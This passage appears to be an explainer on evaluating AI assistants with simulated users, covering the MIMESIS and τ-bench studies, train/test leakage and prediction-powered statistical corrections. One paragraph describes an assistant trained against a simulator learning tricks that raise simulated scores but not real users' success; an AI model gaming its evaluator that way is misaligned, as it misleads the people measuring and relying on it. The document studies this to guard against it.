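Phan and colleagues built MIMESIS to play the user when training assistants. They trained one assistant with GPT-5.5 as the user and another with MIMESIS, then tested both in eight environments with nine simulated users that neither had encountered in training. The assistant trained with MIMESIS scored higher with all nine, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1. Adding advice based on the simulator's private thoughts during training raised its average to 31.1.

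This is good evidence that the assistant hadn't merely learned the quirks of one simulator. It doesn't show that real people would find the assistant more helpful, because all nine test users were language models, which may share habits that people lack. Phan and colleagues mention an earlier study by Suh and colleagues in which 283 people tried assistants trained with different simulators.

### Sounding human and following the script

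Specialised training did not help on τ-bench. The four simulators trained to imitate users or people scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the index of similarity to people, while the best general model scored 76.0. Zhou and colleagues attribute these simulators' low success rates to trouble with complicated instructions, which may also partly explain their low similarity scores. All four are small, but size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-7B, a general assistant of similar size, scored 69.5.

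The models' training data probably matters too. The version of HumanLM in the study was trained on opinions, and it did worst at sharing information the way customers do. UserLM was trained with vague summaries of a goal, whereas a τ-bench customer receives exact instructions about which items to exchange and what to do if they can't be exchanged.

Some realistic behaviour by a simulated user can spoil a test. For example, a simulated traveller might mention, as a real one might, that she would also like an aisle seat. If the assistant books it, the final database no longer matches the only state the test counts as correct, so the assistant fails for doing what she asked. An assistant model playing the traveller can avoid this problem by keeping to its script, but that makes the traveller easier to deal with than real customers are.

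The better choice depends on how the researcher scores the test. If only one outcome is correct, an error in the traveller's facts makes the score meaningless, so following instructions should come first. If a judge reads the conversation to see whether the assistant flattered the traveller or noticed her confusion, an unplanned request barely affects the result, and natural behaviour matters more. A researcher could also divide the work, with a tracker deciding which facts the traveller reveals and a trained user model putting them into words.

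MIMESIS suggests that small models can combine the two better than the earlier ones did. Phan and colleagues report that their 9-billion-parameter version scores higher on the τ-bench index than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. When those three large models played the customer, an assistant based on GPT-5.5 completed 82% to 84% of tasks, compared with 63.6% with real people. With each purpose-built simulator, its success rate was within 10.3 points of the human figure. But Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6% with an assistant based on the older GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that number, part of the gap comes from a better assistant, and the simulators that seem closest to people may be harder to serve rather than more realistic.

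### Keeping some people back for the test

A trained simulator can behave like the people in its training data but not like other people. The studies differ in how well they guard against this.

| Simulator | What separates its training from its test |
|---|---|
| UserLM | Different people, and a second collection of chats |
| ChatBench's simulated user | Different questions, but mostly the same people |
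| HumanLM | Later posts and articles; for chats, later turns of the same conversations |
| AutoSim | Different turns, and another year's collection |
| MIMESIS | Several benchmarks, one of them from the same family as its training tasks |

In ChatBench, each participant discussed nine questions with a chatbot, so a random split of the questions puts almost every participant in both the training and test sets. The trained simulator may have learned how these particular people phrase things and what mistakes they make. Its correlations therefore show that it can handle new questions, but not that it can stand in for new people. For HumanLM, this overlap is partly intended, because it is meant to imitate specific individuals.

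Zhou and colleagues did not train a simulator on their 451 participants' conversations, because the index would then have measured how well the simulator had memorized those conversations. They recommend using one set of human conversations to improve a simulator and testing it with different people and tasks.

The danger also exists without training. Suppose a researcher writes 20 versions of the traveller's instructions, compares each with the same group of people and keeps the best. If all 20 are equally realistic and chance moves each result independently by about 3 points, the chosen version will look about 5.6 points more realistic than it is. Comparing that version with new people would expose the error, but trying a twenty-first version on the old group would not.

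Holding some participants back for testing makes the results less precise. With 450 participants, a researcher can estimate an assistant's success rate to within about 4.6 percentage points. If the researcher uses half of them to improve the simulator, the remaining 225 give a margin of about 6.5 points, which makes it harder to tell whether the simulator really improved.

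## How can results from people, simulators and datasets be combined?

A researcher who can afford only a few hundred human conversations can use cheaper tests to decide where to use them. Suppose the airline in the flight example must choose among 20 assistants. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* recommends using simulators to compare assistants broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. Adding a static test at the start gives three stages.

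| Stage | Assistants tested | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions and recorded openings | 20 | Assistants that don't know the fare rules or that comply with plainly harmful requests | Whether an assistant that knows the refund rule will mention it to a traveller who hasn't asked |
| Conversations with several simulators | 6 | Assistants that do badly with every simulator, and leads that depend on one simulator | Errors that all the simulators share |
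| People on a random subset of the same tasks | 3 | Simulated scores or orders that are wrong by more than the sampling error | Results for users unlike the participants, and effects that appear later |

The static stage should remove only clear failures. In ChatBench, GPT-4o's 25-point lead over a small model shrank to 9 points or less when people asked the questions, so a difference of a few points on fixed questions is a poor reason to drop an assistant.

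In the next stage, researchers can learn more from simulators that work in different ways than from several prompts for the same model. One simulator could be a prompted model with a tracker, and another could be a model trained on real users' messages. If the simulators disagree about an assistant, it should go on to the human stage. Even if they agree, they may all be too cooperative, and the τ-bench study warns that agreement among simulators can't replace a human check.

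People then talk to the remaining assistants about randomly chosen tasks that the simulators have already played. To make sure hard cases appear, the researcher can sort the tasks into groups, draw at random within each group, and weight the results by each group's share of all tasks. One of the three assistants should be one that the simulators rejected. Otherwise, the researcher can't find out whether the simulators eliminated a better assistant.

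### Correcting the simulated average

Suppose one of the three succeeds in 78% of simulated conversations over all tasks. On the paired tasks, which both people and the simulator completed, it succeeds 77% of the time with the simulator and 62% of the time with people. The simulator is 15 points too generous on those tasks, so the researcher takes 15 points off the overall score:

$$0.78 + (0.62 - 0.77) = 0.63$$

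This is the simplest case of a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for combining a few trusted measurements with many machine predictions. If $s$ is the simulated result on a task and $y$ the human result, with $N$ simulated tasks and $n$ paired ones, the estimate and its 95% margin of error are

$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - s_i), \qquad \text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{y-s}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{N}}$$

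where $\sigma_{y-s}^2$ is the variance of the differences on paired tasks and $\sigma_s^2$ the variance of the simulated results. The estimate is correct on average however biased the simulator is, because the second term removes the bias.

The combined estimate of 63% is close to the 62% from people alone. The simulator scored 77% on the paired tasks and 78% overall, so its results are used only to adjust for the paired tasks being slightly harder than the rest. This adjustment removes some of the luck in which tasks people got.

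Adding simulated results often reduces the margin of error very little. Suppose a researcher has 300 paired tasks and generates 30,000 simulated ones by varying fares, dates and budgets. If human and simulated results correlate at 0.5, the margin falls from 5.5 points with people alone to 5.2. At a correlation of 0.3 it rises to 6.1, because the correction adds more noise than it removes. The basic method helps here only if the correlation is above about 0.44. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) stress in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that this method can do worse than using the human data alone.

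*PPI++ (2023)* fixes this with a weight $\lambda$ on the simulated results:

$$\hat{V}_\lambda = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(\bar{s}_{\text{all}} - \bar{s}_{\text{paired}})$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is people's average on the paired tasks, and the bracket is the simulator's average over all tasks minus its average on the paired ones. Setting the weight to 0 leaves out the simulator, and setting it to 1 gives the basic method. At a correlation of 0.5, the best weight is about 0.57, which reduces the margin to 4.8 points.

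Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, apply the method to social science experiments in which language models predict how participants would respond. They treat people as the gold standard and the predictions as extra observations that may or may not be informative. Their design also includes a calculation of how many people and predictions to pay for.

### How many people a simulator can save

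The variance of the weighted estimate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{V}_\lambda) = \frac{\sigma_y^2}{n} + \lambda^2 \sigma_s^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{N}\right) - \frac{2\lambda \operatorname{Cov}(y,s)}{n}$$

With unlimited simulation, $1/N$ becomes zero. The variance is then lowest at $\lambda = \operatorname{Cov}(y,s)/\sigma_s^2$, and putting this weight back into the formula gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{V}_\lambda) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_y^2 - \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(y,s)^2}{\sigma_s^2}\right) = \frac{\sigma_y^2\,(1 - \rho^2)}{n}$$

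where $\rho$ is the correlation between human and simulated results on the same task. A study with $m$ human conversations and no simulator has a variance of $\sigma_y^2/m$. The two are equally precise when $n = m(1-\rho^2)$, so the human sample can shrink by at most $\rho^2$. The table applies this to the 1,470 conversations per assistant needed to tell 60% from 65%.

| Correlation | Largest possible saving | Human conversations still needed |
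|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 12% | 1,290 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1,100 |
| 0.65 | 42% | 850 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 530 |

When both results are pass or fail, no unbiased method using the same data can do better in large samples than combining them with a single weight, as Chen, Guo and Li (2026) show in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*. With finer scores, fitting a curve to the relationship between the two results may do somewhat better.

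Published gains have been small. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of moral dilemmas in which Broska and colleagues added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human ones. The combination was equivalent to at most 11,275 human decisions. By the formula above, this implies a correlation of about 0.35, and even unlimited predictions would have raised the figure only to about 11,420. Hullman and colleagues also cite work by Krsteski and colleagues on two large surveys, where the gain was at most 14%.

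Many published correlations are much higher than 0.35, but they usually compare averages, and the formula needs the correlation for single results, which are much noisier. Hullman and colleagues mention two large collections of experiments in which the sizes of human and simulated effects correlated at roughly 0.85 and 0.5. Each effect averages over many participants, so it would be a mistake to square 0.85 and expect a saving of 72%. The 0.63 for ChatBench's trained simulator has the same problem because it compares average accuracy on each question.

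Even a very good simulator can't reliably predict the result of a single conversation. Suppose people's success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100% across tasks, and a simulator has exactly the right success rate on each one. If it plays each task once, its result correlates with a person's at only 1/3, because chance affects both, and the saving is 11%. Averaging many simulator runs per task raises the correlation to 0.58 and the saving to 33%. The remaining variation is between people on the same task. To predict it, the simulator would need information about each participant, such as how patient they are.

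A pilot study can show whether the saving is worthwhile. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) recommends starting with about 100 people and using their results to plan the main study. Its example uses invented data and a budget of 5,000 dollars, with people costing 5 dollars each and predictions 1 cent each. The best plan uses 970 people and is about as precise as a study of 1,900 people without predictions. It still spends 97% of the budget on people, although the invented predictions correlate with outcomes at about 0.77 in one group and 0.64 in the other, far better than in the moral dilemmas.

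### Checking the order

To compare two assistants, a researcher can have people try both on the same tasks and apply the correction to the difference between the assistants' scores. Suppose assistant A leads B by 8 points over all simulated tasks. On 200 paired tasks, A leads by 7 points with the simulator and by 2 points with people. The corrected lead is $8 + (2 - 7) = 3$ points. If the difference on each task has a standard deviation of 0.6, the human comparison alone would have a margin of error of about 8 points, so these results don't show which assistant is better. Reporting only that A scored higher with both people and the simulator would be misleading.

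The simulator may narrow this margin much less than it narrows the margin on each score. In the paired formula from Chen and colleagues, the reduction depends on the correlation between the human difference and the simulated difference. A simulator may correctly show that changing a group booking is harder than changing a single ticket, which helps to predict each assistant's score. But if it doesn't show which assistant handles group bookings better, it adds almost nothing to the comparison.

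### When the correction goes wrong

The correction assumes that the simulator's average error on the paired tasks is the same as on all the others, apart from chance. Choosing the paired tasks at random ensures this. The invented simulator described earlier got the overall average right, at 55%, only because its errors on easy and hard tasks cancelled out. If the researcher gives people only the easy and middling tasks, where the simulator scores 10 points too high, the correction lowers the estimate from the correct 55% to 45%. Participants can cause the same problem by abandoning the hard tasks, and Song and colleagues show that such missing results also bias an analysis that uses only the human data.

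The simulated tasks and customer profiles must also come from the same population as those used with the human participants. Even then, a corrected score applies only to people like them, however many travellers the researcher simulates.

The people whose results correct the simulator must also be different from those whose data improved it. If the same data are used for both, the correction will be too small and the margin of error too narrow. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping, and show with house prices that the resulting intervals contain the true value less often than they should.

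Each new assistant or simulator version needs its own human check, because the simulator's error can change with either. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators overrated ChatGPT but underrated Davinci001, so applying ChatGPT's correction to Davinci001 would have roughly doubled the error, from 8.1 points to 16.6. More simulation can't fix this. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* points out that if the relationship between human and simulated results isn't stable, even infinitely many predictions measure only the effect on the language model.

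Even when all these conditions are met, a small sample can give a poor answer, because the correction has its own sampling error. Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher with enough human data to measure the bias reliably would be just as happy using that data alone. With savings of 10% to 15%, the researcher often would be.

### Choosing or training an assistant with the simulator

A previously measured correction for simulator error is too small for an assistant chosen because it scored best in simulation. Suppose 20 assistants would each succeed with 60% of people, and the simulator overestimates their success rates by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points across assistants. The top scorer in simulation will score about 79%. Subtracting the average error of 10 points leaves 69%, which is still 9 points too high, because the top scorer is the assistant the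 simulator overrated most.

Collecting new human conversations with the winner after it is selected solves this problem, because they measure the simulator's error for that assistant. If people test all 20 assistants before the researcher picks the highest corrected score, that score will probably be inflated by chance differences between participants, so an unbiased estimate requires another group of people.

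Training has a stronger effect, because the assistant can learn tricks that work only on simulated people, such as asking for "all relevant details" instead of asking the specific questions that real travellers need. Its score with simulated people then rises while its score with real people stays the same or falls, so a correction measured before training no longer applies.

A fresh human check after training is still valid, but the simulator may no longer reduce the number of participants needed. If the trained assistant succeeds in nearly every simulated conversation, the simulated results hardly vary from task to task, so they can't predict where people will have trouble. The researcher can test the assistant with a different simulator that wasn't used in training. This catches tricks that work only on the training simulator, but not those that work on language models in general.

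### Matching the evidence to the claim

Choosing a hypothesis to test requires less evidence than confirming one. Hullman and colleagues accept uncorrected simulations for exploratory work of this kind, but not for confirming hypotheses. They cite a study by Cui and colleagues of 156 published experiments, in which language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. The models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people. A positive result in simulation is therefore a reason to run a human study, but weak evidence of what that study will find.

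The table gives the least evidence that would support each kind of claim about an assistant.

| Claim | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|
| It knows a rule, or refuses a plainly harmful request | Answers to fixed questions that were not in its training data |
| It is capable of misleading a user | One simulated transcript that a person has read and checked |
| A new version is worth testing with people | A lead over the old version with several different simulators |
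| It does better with people than another assistant does | People using both on a random subset of tasks, with a margin of error that excludes a tie |
| It succeeds with a certain share of people | People on a random subset of tasks, with or without the statistical correction |
| It works well for a particular group | Human results from members of that group |
| It misleads a certain share of its users | A random sample of real conversations and a judge who can check the facts |
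| Training with a simulator made it better for people | New human conversations with the versions from before and after training |
| Non-experts can supervise it with a given method | Non-experts using the method, with experts or known answers to check the results |
| It changes people's beliefs or harms them | A comparison with similar people who didn't use it, preferably chosen at random, with later follow-up if the claim is about lasting effects |
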